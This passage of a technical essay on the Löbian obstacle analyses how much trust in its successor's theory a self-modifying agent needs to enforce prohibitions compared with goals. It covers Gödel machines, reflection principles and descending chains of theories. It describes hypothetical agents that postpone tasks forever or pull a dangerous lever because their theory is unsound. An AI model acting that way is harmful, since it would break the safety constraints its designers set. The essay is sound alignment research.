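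- **(5)** The same holds for predicates of an observation and an action. There are finitely many of each, so numbers can stand for them. The predicate needed here is "after this observation, this action scores at least as well as the successor's fallback".
- **(6)** T proves that, whatever the successor observes, either T′ proves this comparison for the action it takes, or the action is the fallback. The parent establishes this by inspecting the code.
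- **(7)** From (5) and (6), T proves the statement required in (3).

The proof fails at (4) when both agents use the same theory. Conditions (1) and (2) are assumptions about the environment that may well hold, (6) is a fact about a program, and the remaining steps follow once (4) is established. If T and T′ are both ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, then (4) is false (assuming, as mathematicians generally do, that ZFC is consistent), and the agent cannot justify the rewrite.

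Condition (4) covers every predicate, which is more than the argument uses. Limiting it to the comparisons in (5) does not help, because trust in those alone makes the fallback provably the worst policy. In the lever room, T would prove that pulling lever 7 is at least as good as doing nothing. Fallenstein and Soares also show that an agent with (4) as an axiom could put off a task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox.

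### Gödel machines and the meaning of "doing nothing"

Fallenstein and Soares extend their result to the Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber (2005). A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In Schmidhuber's description, the initial software contains axioms about the machine's hardware, its utility function, what is known about the environment, the costs of actions and computations, and the software itself. It also contains a program that searches for proofs and a first policy for solving problems, which need not be good.

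In the 2014 paper's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester and checker whose fallback is to continue as the same machine. To become another Gödel machine with the same theory, it has to trust that theory, as any parent would, so the obstacle arises there. It also arises from the fallback, because the machine has to prove that rewriting is better than continuing unchanged. It can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that the version that continues will be able to prove anything. That version might accept any policy, including by luck the best one. The current machine therefore can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than not rewriting.

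This second difficulty also affects prohibitions, because "the agent does nothing" can mean that it does nothing now or that it never acts again. In the lever room, the levers lock after one pull, and line 4 of the parent's argument treats a successor that pulls nothing as finished. But if the levers never lock and the successor stays in the room, it may pull nothing this minute and still pull lever 7 in the next. To show that no gas ever escapes, the parent then has to trust the successor's later proofs too, so line 4 needs the same missing premise as line 2. A default that switches the successor off permanently avoids this problem.

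Schmidhuber foresaw a limit like this. He claims that the machine's rewrites are globally optimal relative to Gödel's restrictions on provability, and he thinks these restrictions shouldn't worry us because humans can't do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. This answer is reasonable for rewrites that nobody can justify, but less convincing for an exact copy of the machine. A person who trusts T can justify the copy by the same argument that justified building the original, but the machine can't.

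### Is this only undecidability?

A programmer may object that this problem is familiar, and that a parent could vet its successors the way programmers vet programs. Rice's theorem (1953) covers properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Never pulls lever 7" is one such property. Programmers live with this limit by writing programs in a form that is easy to check and rejecting any they can't verify. They lose some safe programs, but plenty remain.

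This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, and the prohibition-only rule already follows it by rejecting every action without a proof of safety. The Löbian obstacle is a different problem. It arises even for a single program that the parent understands completely, such as a copy of itself. A programmer who proposes to accept only rewrites that come with a safety proof presumably expects the resulting system to be safe, because whatever has a valid safety proof is safe. The agent itself can't prove this premise, which is line 2 of the parent's argument.

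The lever room shows the difference, because nothing about the levers is undecidable. There are ten levers, every wire has an end, and T settles Safe(*b*) for each one. The parent still can't approve the successor, because the statement it needs but can't prove is about T's own proofs. Someone outside the room who believes that T is consistent can see that the successor will never prove Safe(7). By contrast, no such belief would produce a test that sorts all programs correctly, because Rice's theorem rules that test out.

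The programmer could insist on successors that are easy to check, such as a controller with so few internal states that the parent can examine every transition. That works, and it requires no trust in proofs because such a controller does not act on proofs. The difficulty returns with a long line of successors, each designed by a more capable predecessor. Nobody at the start can examine the transitions of the millionth agent, so the first agent has to argue that the millionth will be safe because the one before it builds only safe agents, and so on back to the beginning. When "builds only safe agents" means "builds only agents that it has proved safe", that argument uses line 2 again.

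Undecidability results about self-modification therefore need to be applied here with care. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The paper represents self-modification as a computable function that turns each program into its next version. Its main theorem on this subject states that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rewrite preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof correctly treats "keeps its status after the rewrite" as a property of what a program does and applies Rice's theorem to it.

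The paper then infers that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and tell whether its next version will be safe. The paper's own example is a counterexample to this inference. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rewrite removes every output except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. It is undecidable in the example whether the current program is safe, but the inference is about programs already known to be safe.

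The theorem also assumes that a program that never produces anything is unsafe, whereas under most prohibitions doing nothing is safe. If doing nothing counts as safe, the inference can still be repaired for some rewrites. Suppose each program in a family runs some long calculation and pulls the harmless lever 2 if it ever finishes, so all of them are safe. Suppose also that the rewrite produces a program that waits for the old version to choose a lever and then pulls lever 7. The next version is dangerous exactly when the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can predict that for every calculation. This result does apply to prohibitions, but it only rules out a test that works for all programs.

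The claim that a certifiable system must eventually stop changing is easier to refute. A series of controllers could alternate forever between pulling lever 1 and pulling lever 2, each in a fresh copy of the room, and two short proofs about wires would cover the whole series. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of rewrites, though this would somewhat limit self-improvement. Under the prohibition-only rule, a small set does not avoid the Löbian obstacle. Even if the only available rewrite were an exact copy of the parent, the parent would still lack line 2.

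### Would a simpler prohibition help?

Replacing "no gas escapes", a complicated claim about the physical world, with a simpler prohibition does not remove the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares substitute "0 = 1", a very simple false sentence, into condition (4). The result is again Con(T), so the parent cannot prove even this about a successor that shares its theory.

The derivation for lever 7 works for any predicate. If T proves that a prohibition forbids some action, the trust statement for that action is equivalent to Con(T), however simple the prohibition is. If T can neither prove nor refute that an action is allowed, T still can't prove the trust statement for it, by Löb's theorem. So T can prove the trust statement for every available action only if it proves that every available action is allowed, in which case the prohibition forbids none of them.

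The obstacle can arise even for a simple rule such as "the number of the lever must not be 7". If the successor pulls lever *b* only after finding a T-proof of "*b* ≠ 7", the parent needs to know that the successor will never prove "7 ≠ 7", which again requires Con(T). If the successor's program instead compares *b* with 7 directly and pulls no lever when they are equal, the parent can see from the code that the successor never pulls lever 7, and line 2 is no longer needed. Both versions enforce the same rule, but only the first makes the successor's actions depend on the existence of a proof.

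In the lever room, the successor could also test for gas directly, using a wire-tracing routine that the parent has proved correct. In other settings, there is usually no routine that settles whether an arbitrary action leads to disaster. If a designer replaces proofs with a fixed test, the successor will refuse all safe actions that the test does not recognise, even those that the successor can prove are safe.

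## How much trust a prohibition needs compared with a goal

Vouching in advance for a new agent's judgements seemed equally hard whether they concern usefulness or harmlessness, and in the lever room it is. Because the levers lock after one pull, a short calculation settles both whether a lever releases gas and whether it fills the tank. T refutes "lever 2 fills the tank" just as it refutes "lever 7 releases no gas", so the derivation for lever 7 also applies to lever 2, and the trust statement for either sentence is equivalent to Con(T).

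The two rules differ only in a room that keeps running. Suppose the levers still lock after one pull, but each lever starts machinery that may run forever, one step per second. Suppose also that a program can compute the state of the room after any number of steps. The prohibition and the goal now become:

- Safe(*b*): for every *t*, there is no gas in the room *t* steps after someone pulls lever *b*.
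- Fills(*b*): for some *t*, the tank is full *t* steps after someone pulls lever *b*.

### Statements that a finite run can refute or confirm

A *Π1 statement* (read "pi-one") has the form "every number passes this computable test", and a *Σ1 statement* ("sigma-one") has the form "some number passes this computable test". Safe(*b*) is Π1 and Fills(*b*) is Σ1. Negating a Π1 statement gives a Σ1 statement, and vice versa.

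If a lever releases gas at step 4,000, anyone who runs the program that far has refuted Safe(*b*). But if the lever is harmless, no finite run confirms it, since gas might still appear later. For the goal, a full tank at step 4,000 confirms Fills(*b*), while an empty tank at step 4,000 leaves the question open. (People who verify programs draw a similar line between safety and liveness properties.)

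An action rule concerns conditional statements, such as "if I pull this lever, no gas ever escapes". Fallenstein explains in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that such a conditional is Π1 whenever its conclusion is, provided a bounded calculation can settle whether the agent takes the action. Fallenstein's example of a conclusion is "do not destroy the world", which is Π1 if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time. The room in the running example meets both conditions by construction, but for the physical world they are assumptions about physics.

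### Consistency is enough for a Π1 prohibition

To trust a successor under a Π1 prohibition, the parent needs the reflection principle "if □π, then π" for every Π1 statement π. This principle is equivalent to Con(T).

Reflection for Π1 statements implies Con(T), because it includes reflection for "0 = 1", which is Con(T). The statement "0 = 1" counts as Π1 because it is equivalent to "every number passes a test that no number passes".

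For the other direction, suppose that T proves a false Π1 statement, "every number passes the test". Then some number *n* fails the test. Because the test is computable, T can prove that *n* fails by carrying out the calculation. But T also proves that *n* passes, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no false Π1 theorems.

The parent needs this argument as a theorem of T. For any Π1 statement π, it runs as follows.

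1. T ⊢ ¬π → □¬π. *If some number fails the test, the calculation that shows this gives a proof of ¬π.*
2. T ⊢ (□π ∧ □¬π) → □(0 = 1). *A proof of π and a proof of its negation combine into a proof of a contradiction.*
3. T ⊢ (□π ∧ ¬π) → □(0 = 1). *By line 1, ¬π supplies the □¬π that line 2 needs.*
4. T ⊢ Con(T) → (□π → π). *This is line 3 rearranged.*

The argument depends on line 1. The Löb condition C3 is the special case of line 1 for the statement "φ is provable", which is Σ1 because it means "some number encodes a proof of φ".

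The derivation for lever 7 showed that trusting one particular safety proof amounts to assuming Con(T). This result is more useful because the single assumption Con(T) covers every lever and every other Π1 prohibition. A parent that could prove Con(T) would have the premise its safety argument was missing.

*Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues, 2014) states the assumptions this argument uses in a lemma that does not mention prohibitions. Reflection for a class of statements is equivalent to consistency if the class contains a contradiction such as "0 = 1" and if, whenever a statement in the class is false, its negation is provable. The second condition must itself be a theorem, as line 1 is here.

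*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives a version of the equivalence, for universal statements about easily computed tests, that even a very weak theory of arithmetic can prove. It covers both reflection for one sentence at a time and uniform reflection, which allows a variable inside the box. The parent needs uniform reflection because its premise begins "for every lever *b*".

Consistency does not protect the agent from a wrong description of the room. Suppose lever 7 releases gas, but T's wiring diagram shows it connected to nothing. T may prove Safe(7), because no gas appears at any step of the simulation, and still be consistent, because it has no proof that gas escapes in the real room. Whether the program matches the room is an empirical question that no form of reflection can answer.

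### A goal without a deadline needs more

The same argument fails at line 1 for Σ1 statements. If a lever never fills the tank, then "the tank is not full at any step" is a true Π1 statement, but T does not prove some true Π1 statements, such as Con(T).

The parent therefore needs reflection for Σ1 statements as a separate assumption. As *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains, this principle is true if T proves no false Σ1 sentence, and a single sentence of arithmetic can express it. For instance, it guarantees that if T proves a search will end, the search does end.

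Logicians also call this property *1-consistency*, meaning that T remains consistent when one adds any true Π1 statement to it. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) includes the equivalence in a more general proposition. If T proves a false Σ1 statement, adding its true negation produces a contradiction. Conversely, if adding a true Π1 statement produces a contradiction, T already proves that statement's negation, which is a false Σ1 statement.

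A 1-consistent theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every false statement. But T cannot prove that its consistency implies its 1-consistency. Towsner and Walsh (2025) give a short proof of a similar fact for second-order arithmetic, a language that also quantifies over sets of numbers, in *A classification of incompleteness statements*, and their proof adapts easily. Let T be sound, and suppose that T + Con(T), the theory T with Con(T) as an extra axiom, proves Σ1 reflection for T.

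1. T + Con(T) ⊢ □¬Con(T) → ¬Con(T). *"T is inconsistent" is a Σ1 statement, so this is one of the cases of Σ1 reflection.*
2. T + Con(T) ⊢ ¬□¬Con(T). *The larger theory has Con(T) as an axiom, so the conclusion of line 1 is false and its premise must be false too.*
3. T + Con(T) ⊢ Con(T + Con(T)). *If T does not refute Con(T), then adding Con(T) to T produces no contradiction. This is line 2 in other words.*

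So T + Con(T) proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. But T is sound and Con(T) is true, so all the axioms of T + Con(T) are true and the theory is consistent. The supposition is therefore false.

The same argument works with any other true Π1 statement in place of Con(T). It also covers any collection of such statements, because a proof of Σ1 reflection would use only finitely many of them, and those can be combined into a single Π1 statement. So even a parent that had somehow learned every Π1 truth, and could therefore identify every harmless lever as harmless, could not derive the trust that an open-ended goal requires.

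### A false theory that keeps its prohibitions

The earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" (PA* from here on), shows how the two kinds of trust differ in practice.

Suppose a lever starts a computer that searches every possible text in turn for a PA proof of "0 = 1" and fills the tank if it finds one. PA* proves that this lever fills the tank, because its extra axiom implies that the search will succeed. An agent that follows the goal rule and uses PA* may therefore pull the lever and wait. But PA is consistent, so the search never ends and the tank stays empty.

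The agent never gets a reason to stop waiting. After a million steps, PA* proves that none of the texts so far was a proof of "0 = 1", but also that a later one will be. The same is true after a billion steps. PA* never proves a contradiction, because the extra axiom doesn't specify when the search will end.

PA* is consistent, so all its Π1 theorems are true. If a prohibition-only agent uses PA* to prove that a lever never releases gas, then the lever never does, even if the proof uses the false axiom.

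The false axiom can still keep this agent from taking a harmless action. Suppose another lever starts the same search but releases gas if the search succeeds. This lever is harmless because the search never succeeds. PA* proves that the lever releases gas and, being consistent, does not also prove that it is safe, so the agent does not pull it. A veto agent with PA* could wrongly veto the same lever. "Gas escapes at some time" is a Σ1 statement, so consistency alone does not guarantee that every veto is correct.

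The prohibition-only agent with PA* is safe, and so is an exact copy of it, but the agent can't justify building the copy. PA* contains all the axioms of PA, so from "PA is inconsistent" it proves that PA* is inconsistent, and therefore that a PA* proof of Safe(7) exists. No such proof exists, but the agent's theory implies that the copy might find one and pull the gas lever.

### Weaker trust, but still too much for one shared theory

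Unlike PA*, a sound theory does not refute its own consistency, but it cannot prove it either. Towsner and Walsh restate Gödel's second theorem in a form that closely fits the prohibition-only rule: no sufficiently strong theory whose axioms a program can list, and whose Π1 theorems are all true, proves that all its Π1 theorems are true. If parent and successor share a theory T, a Π1 prohibition requires Con(T), which T cannot prove. An open-ended goal requires 1-consistency, which T cannot prove either because it implies Con(T), so the Löbian obstacle blocks both rules.

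The weaker requirement matters when parent and successor use different theories. Suppose the successor works in PA and the parent in PA + Con(PA). Under the prohibition-only rule, the parent can prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, so it may build the successor and give it access to every lever, including lever 7. The parent also loses none of the successor's results. A lemma in *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles* (2013) implies that every Π1 theorem of a theory S is also a theorem of PA + Con(S).

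The same parent cannot use this argument for an open-ended goal such as a full tank. Its extra axiom lets it prove that PA is consistent but not that PA is 1-consistent, so it would need a stronger axiom to trust the same successor. Fallenstein uses the weaker requirement for Π1 goals to construct an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is consistent.

A prohibition requires less trust than a goal, but the difference matters little when the theory is PA. Most people who believe that PA is consistent believe it because they think its axioms are true, and true axioms make the Σ1 theorems true as well, so a human designer would readily grant both kinds of trust. The difference matters more when the theory contains an axiom that the designer is less sure of, such as one of the stronger axioms that set theorists study. If that axiom turns out to be false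 but consistent with the rest, a prohibition-only agent may become too cautious, while a goal-seeking agent may wait forever for something that will never happen.

### Deadlines and discounted scores

The division between Π1 and Σ1 does not match the ordinary division between prohibitions and goals. "The tank never falls below half full" is a goal for whoever runs the room, but it is Π1. A goal with a deadline also requires only that T be consistent. A finite calculation settles whether "the tank is full within 1,000 steps" is true, so if the statement is false, T can prove that it is false, and a consistent T cannot also prove that it is true.

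The agent with PA* would handle such a deadline correctly. PA* proves, by checking, that the search for a contradiction does not succeed within 1,000 steps, so if the agent had to fill the tank by then, it would not pull the lever that starts the search.

A deadline also keeps an agent from postponing a task indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. The agent can press it now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. It reasons this way at every step and never presses the button. With a deadline, the argument for waiting fails at the last step because the agent cannot leave the task to a later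 version of itself.

Many designs score an outcome over time and do not name a deadline. Fallenstein and Soares show that a common version of this can also take Π1 form. Let *u*(*a*, *t*) be the expected score, between 0 and 1, that action *a* brings at step *t*. Each step has a weight γₜ, called a *discount factor*, and all the weights together add up to a finite total. The agent must prove that the action does at least as well as the fallback:

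Σₜ γₜ·*u*(*a*, *t*) ≥ Σₜ γₜ·*u*(fallback, *t*)

Both sides are infinite sums, so no finite calculation evaluates either of them. Fallenstein and Soares replace the inequality with an equivalent statement about finite calculations. For all step numbers *m* and *n*,

[Σ γₜ·*u*(*a*, *t*) for *t* ≤ *m*] + [Σ γₜ for *t* > *m*] ≥ [Σ γₜ·*u*(fallback, *t*) for *t* ≤ *n*]

The left side is what the action has earned by step *m* plus the most it could still earn, which is a perfect score at every later step. The right side is what the fallback has earned by step *n*. If the left side is ever smaller, the action must end up with less than the fallback. If it is never smaller, letting *m* and *n* go to infinity gives the original inequality. The sum of the remaining weights is the total weight minus the finite sum of the weights already used. So if the scores, the weights and the total weight are computable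 fractions, a program can check the inequality for any pair (*m*, *n*), and the statement that it holds for every pair is Π1.

For example, let the weights be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. Suppose the fallback earns 1/2 at every step, for a discounted total of 1. The action earns nothing until the tank is full and 1 at every step from then on. If the tank is full from step 1, the action's total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the same as the fallback's. If the tank is still empty at step 1, the action can earn at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2 in total, and the fallback has already earned 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. With this discounting, the action can match the fallback only if the tank is full by step 1, so the pair (1, 1) refutes the claim that the action is at least as good.

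Kumar and Fallenstein's minimum utility requirement can be a prohibition or a goal, depending on where the minimum *c* is set. If the discounted score must be at least *c*, the requirement is Π1 for every computable fraction *c*, so a designer can raise *c* from "do no harm" to "achieve something" without needing a stronger form of trust.

A criterion can lose its Π1 form if it requires a rewrite to be strictly better than continuing unchanged, not just as good. The Gödel machine must prove strict improvement. With discounted scores, "strictly better" is a Σ1 statement: for some *m* and *n*, the action's score by step *m* exceeds the most that the fallback could earn in total, given its score up to step *n*. If the fallback never earns anything and the action earns something only once the tank is full, "strictly better" just means that the tank fills at some time. The designer can restore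 the Π1 form by requiring a fixed margin, such as "better by at least 0.01", but the agent must then reject smaller improvements.

### Prohibitions that need more than consistency

Some rules that people would call safety constraints are not Π1. For example, a designer might forbid the agent to put the room into a state that cannot be reversed. This rule requires that for every time *t*, there is some sequence of commands that would bring the room back to normal. It has the form "for every number, there is some number such that…", which logicians call *Π2*.

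Łełyk and Walsh's general proposition that trust in Π2 theorems is equivalent to 1-consistency also covers this case. If T proves the recovery statement, it proves a Σ1 statement for each time, "some sequence of commands works from here". If T is 1-consistent, all those Σ1 statements are true, and so is the recovery statement. Conversely, every Σ1 statement becomes Π2 when a redundant "for every number" is added in front. The recovery constraint therefore needs the same trust as the open-ended goal of filling the tank.

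An agent can break this constraint even if the theory it uses is consistent. Suppose pulling a lever shuts the room's only door, the lock opens only if a search finds a contradiction in PA, and the agent can then do nothing but wait. PA* is consistent, yet it proves that at any time, waiting long enough will open the door. A prohibition-only agent that uses PA* may therefore pull the lever, and the door will stay shut forever because the search never succeeds.

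The constraint becomes Π1 if it limits the number of commands needed to restore the room, as in "At every time, at most 100 commands would restore the room." If the room accepts only finitely many different commands, there are finitely many sequences of at most 100 commands, and a program can try all of them from the room's state at any time *t*. This version of the constraint therefore requires trust only in consistency.

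A prohibition can need more trust than an open-ended goal. Suppose an alarm may ring occasionally, but the agent must not make it ring infinitely often. The constraint is then "there is a time after which the alarm never rings", which is a *Σ2* statement. By the same proposition, trust in Σ2 theorems is equivalent to 2-consistency, meaning that T stays consistent if one adds any true Π2 statement. 2-consistency is strictly stronger than 1-consistency, by the earlier argument applied one level up.

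The differences between these levels matter enough that logicians use reflection principles to compare and classify theories, as Beklemishev (2005) surveys in *Reflection principles and provability algebras in formal arithmetic*. Cordón–Franco and colleagues cite an early example, a 1968 theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Levy about primitive recursive arithmetic. Many logicians take this weak theory to capture the most cautious kind of mathematical reasoning. Kreisel and Levy proved that adding uniform reflection for all its formulas gives exactly PA.

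The table lists what the parent has to know about the successor's theory for each rule, assuming that the environment is computable.

| Rule | Usual description | Form | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gas at any time | prohibition | Π1 | consistency |
| At every time, at most 100 commands would restore the room | prohibition | Π1 | consistency |
| Tank full within 1,000 steps | goal | settled by a finite calculation | consistency |
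| Discounted score at least *c* | either | Π1 | consistency |
| Tank full at some time | goal | Σ1 | 1-consistency |
| Recovery always possible, with no time limit | prohibition | Π2 | 1-consistency |
| Alarm rings only finitely often | prohibition | Σ2 | 2-consistency |

A designer who wants to rely on consistency alone can often rewrite a rule to include a limit, but must choose the limit before knowing what the successor will discover. If the limit on recovery is 100 commands, the agent must reject an otherwise excellent action after which recovery would take 101. If the limit is a billion commands, the rule is still Π1, but it permits states from which nobody could recover the room in practice.

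## What the known repairs give a prohibition-only agent

Under a Π1 prohibition, the parent needs to know only that its successor's theory is consistent, but it cannot prove this if the successor shares its theory. Most repairs therefore give the successor a different theory. Others shorten the period for which the parent vouches for its successor, or replace proofs with probabilities. These repairs were mostly designed for goal-seeking agents, so we still need to ask whether any of them has fewer drawbacks or works better under a prohibition.

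### Giving each successor a weaker theory

Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest repair, from the 2013 tiling paper. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus reflection for everything Tₙ proves. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever its successor proves in T₆ is true, so the parent's argument works. That successor can build one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, which contains no reflection axioms, and the argument cannot justify an eighth. The designer also has to accept a little more than ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares derive the consistency of all these theories from the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set.

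For a Π1 prohibition, adding a consistency statement at each step is enough. Let C₀ be PA, and let Cₖ₊₁ be PA plus the axiom Con(Cₖ). An agent that reasons in C₇ can approve a successor that reasons in C₆. This still allows only seven rewrites, but the designer has to believe much less.

A prohibition-only agent can do better if its first theory contains one stronger axiom, "PA is 1-consistent". This theory proves that Cₖ is consistent for every *k*, by induction:

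1. C₀ is consistent, because every 1-consistent theory is consistent.
2. Suppose that Cₖ is consistent but Cₖ₊₁ is not. Since Cₖ₊₁ is PA plus Con(Cₖ), PA must then refute Con(Cₖ).
3. So PA proves "Cₖ is inconsistent". This is a Σ1 statement, and a 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ1 statements, so Cₖ is inconsistent after all. This contradicts the supposition.

The first agent may therefore give its successor the theory C₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which allows a million further rewrites, but it has to choose that number at the first rewrite. An open-ended goal allows a similar descent with 1-consistency statements instead of consistency statements, but the first agent then needs the axiom that PA is 2-consistent.

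Each generation also loses some permitted actions. Suppose a lever starts a search for a contradiction in C₅ and releases gas if the search succeeds. C₆ proves the lever is safe because it has Con(C₅) as an axiom. C₅ cannot prove this, so an agent with C₆ is permitted to pull the lever, but its successor with C₅ is not. Under a prohibition, weaker theories make later agents more cautious but no more dangerous.

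### Why an endless chain needs more than a definition

An endless chain of theories would let the agent rewrite itself any number of times. Using W₀, it could trust a successor that uses W₁, which could trust one that uses W₂, and so on. The definition looks circular because each theory's axioms refer to the next theory. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents Will Sawin's proof that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies a definition of this kind.

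A well-defined theory can still be inconsistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently proved that the theories in a chain a program can list cannot all be consistent if a weak theory of arithmetic proves, for all *n* at once, that each theory proves the next one consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) give a new proof in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*. A shorter argument covers the case where every theory in the chain contains PA, and PA proves "for every *n*, Wₙ proves Con(Wₙ₊₁)". Let X be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent".

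1. Reason in PA + X, and let Wₙ be a consistent theory in the chain.
2. Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Wₙ proves X.
3. Wₙ is consistent, contains PA and proves X, so PA + X is consistent.
4. PA + X has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so PA proves that X is false.

PA's theorems are true, so every theory in the chain is inconsistent, and an agent using one of them could justify pulling lever 7. The argument assumes only that each theory proves the next one consistent, which is exactly the trust that a Π1 prohibition needs. This kind of chain therefore fails even if the agent is restricted to prohibitions.

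### A guarded chain that proves a falsehood

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper escapes this argument with a guard, a condition that PA can confirm for each number but cannot prove for all numbers together. Let ψ(*n*) be "*n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Each theory Wₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

ψ(*n*) → for every *x*, if Wₙ₊₁ proves φ(*x*), then φ(*x*).

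If ZF is consistent, PA can prove ψ(*n*) for any particular *n* by decoding *n*. So each Wₙ proves full reflection for the next theory, and an agent can approve successors forever. But "ψ(*n*) holds for every *n*" is the sentence Con(ZF), which PA cannot prove. PA therefore cannot prove that every theory in the chain proves full reflection for the next, and the argument about X does not apply.

To show that W₀ is consistent, suppose first that ZF is inconsistent, so that the guard fails at some first number *n*, which encodes a contradiction in ZF. PA would prove this, so the extra axioms of Wₙ would have no effect and Wₙ would be equivalent to PA. The theory before it would be equivalent to PA plus reflection for PA, and so on up to W₀. This is a finite stack like the one from T₀ to T₇, and ZF proves that every such stack over PA is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then W₀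 is consistent".

If W₀ were inconsistent, ZF could check the contradiction and prove that W₀ is inconsistent. By the implication just established, ZF would then also prove Con(ZF), which a consistent ZF cannot do. So W₀ is consistent if ZF is. W₀ proves Con(W₁), which is a Π1 statement, and a consistent theory proves no false Π1 statements, so W₁ is consistent too. The same step then applies to each later theory in turn. Łełyk and Walsh use this argument to prove a closely related theorem of Albert Visser.

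These theories nevertheless prove that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose we add Con(ZF) as an axiom to every theory in the chain. The guard then holds for all *n*, so no numbers need to be decoded. One case of the reflection axiom reads "if Wₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". Con(ZF) contradicts the conclusion, so Wₙ + Con(ZF) proves that Wₙ₊₁ does not refute Con(ZF), and hence that Wₙ₊₁ + Con(ZF) is consistent. PA can carry out this reasoning for every *n*, so the enlarged theories form a chain without an effective guard. By the argument about X they are all inconsistent, so each original theory Wₙ refutes Con(ZF).

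Like the false axiom of PA*, this false theorem can make a goal-seeking agent wait forever for a search that never succeeds.

A prohibition-only agent avoids this harm because each Wₙ is consistent, so all its Π1 theorems are true. (This is inferred from the published consistency proof, not stated in it.) An agent that starts with W₀ can therefore approve an endless line of successors without any of them releasing gas, provided their description of the room is correct. As with PA*, the falsehood only makes them refuse some harmless levers.

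### A chain of sound theories for Π1 statements

Fallenstein removes the false theorem by asking for less trust. In this construction, which Fallenstein worked out with Paul Christiano, each theory Sₙ is PA plus the single axiom

ψ(*n*) → Con(Sₙ₊₁),

where ψ(*n*) now concerns contradictions in ZFC. As before, PA confirms ψ(*n*) for each *n*, so Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent and can trust its Π1 theorems. The consistency proof is almost the same. Once it establishes that every Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of every Sₙ is true, and so the theories are sound.

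The derivation of the false theorem breaks down here. Sₙ + Con(ZFC) proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, but not that Sₙ₊₁ + Con(ZFC) is. To prove the latter, Sₙ would have to trust Sₙ₊₁ on the Σ1 sentence "ZFC is inconsistent". The chain is sound because it uses only the weaker trust that a prohibition needs.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate a Π1 prohibition with the test "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", which must hold for every ℓ. An agent with such a prohibition can justify an unlimited number of rewrites by moving along the chain S₀, S₁, S₂, and so on. The chain also works for agents that must earn at least a minimum discounted score, because that requirement is Π1 too.

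Later theories are still weaker, because Sₙ proves Con(Sₙ₊₁) and Sₙ₊₁ does not. Fallenstein shows that the decline eventually stops by one standard measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. An agent that starts there never becomes weaker by this measure.

The designer has to believe that ZFC is consistent, which is a strong assumption for an agent that reasons in arithmetic. Fallenstein therefore also offers a version in which the guard looks for contradictions in S₀ itself. If S₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories Cₖ from the finite descent, so a designer who believes that every Cₖ is consistent can conclude that S₀ is too.

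Łełyk and Walsh remark that descending sequences generally involve self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that there may be none with only natural theories. That would matter more to a mathematician looking for a natural hierarchy than to an agent's designer, who needs only a proof that the axioms are true.

### Which kinds of trust can continue forever

Fallenstein's chain suggests that the theories in an endless chain might be able to trust the next one only about Π1 statements. Pakhomov and Walsh, and later Łełyk and Walsh, show that this trust can extend to more complex statements, up to a limit. The table covers only chains in which a program can list the axioms of every theory, since an agent could not use any other kind.

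| Trust in the next theory | Example of a rule that needs it | Is an endless chain possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No gas at any time | Yes, with sound theories and a quick check at each step |
| 1-consistency | Tank full at some time | Yes, with sound theories but extremely long checks |
| 2-consistency | Alarm rings only finitely often | No, if the first theory is itself 2-consistent |

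Pakhomov and Walsh prove the negative result by strengthening the argument about X. That argument works only if PA proves that each theory vouches for the next, and a guard can prevent PA from proving this. But the statement has the form "for every *n*, there is a proof", which is Π2. A 2-consistent theory is compatible with every true Π2 statement, so Pakhomov and Walsh can add this one to the first theory whether or not PA proves it, and a guard does not block the strengthened argument.

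Full reflection includes trust in 2-consistency, so any endless chain with full reflection must start with a theory that is not 2-consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore could not have avoided false theorems by choosing a better guard. The same limit applies to a prohibition such as "the alarm must not ring infinitely often", but not to an open-ended goal such as filling the tank.

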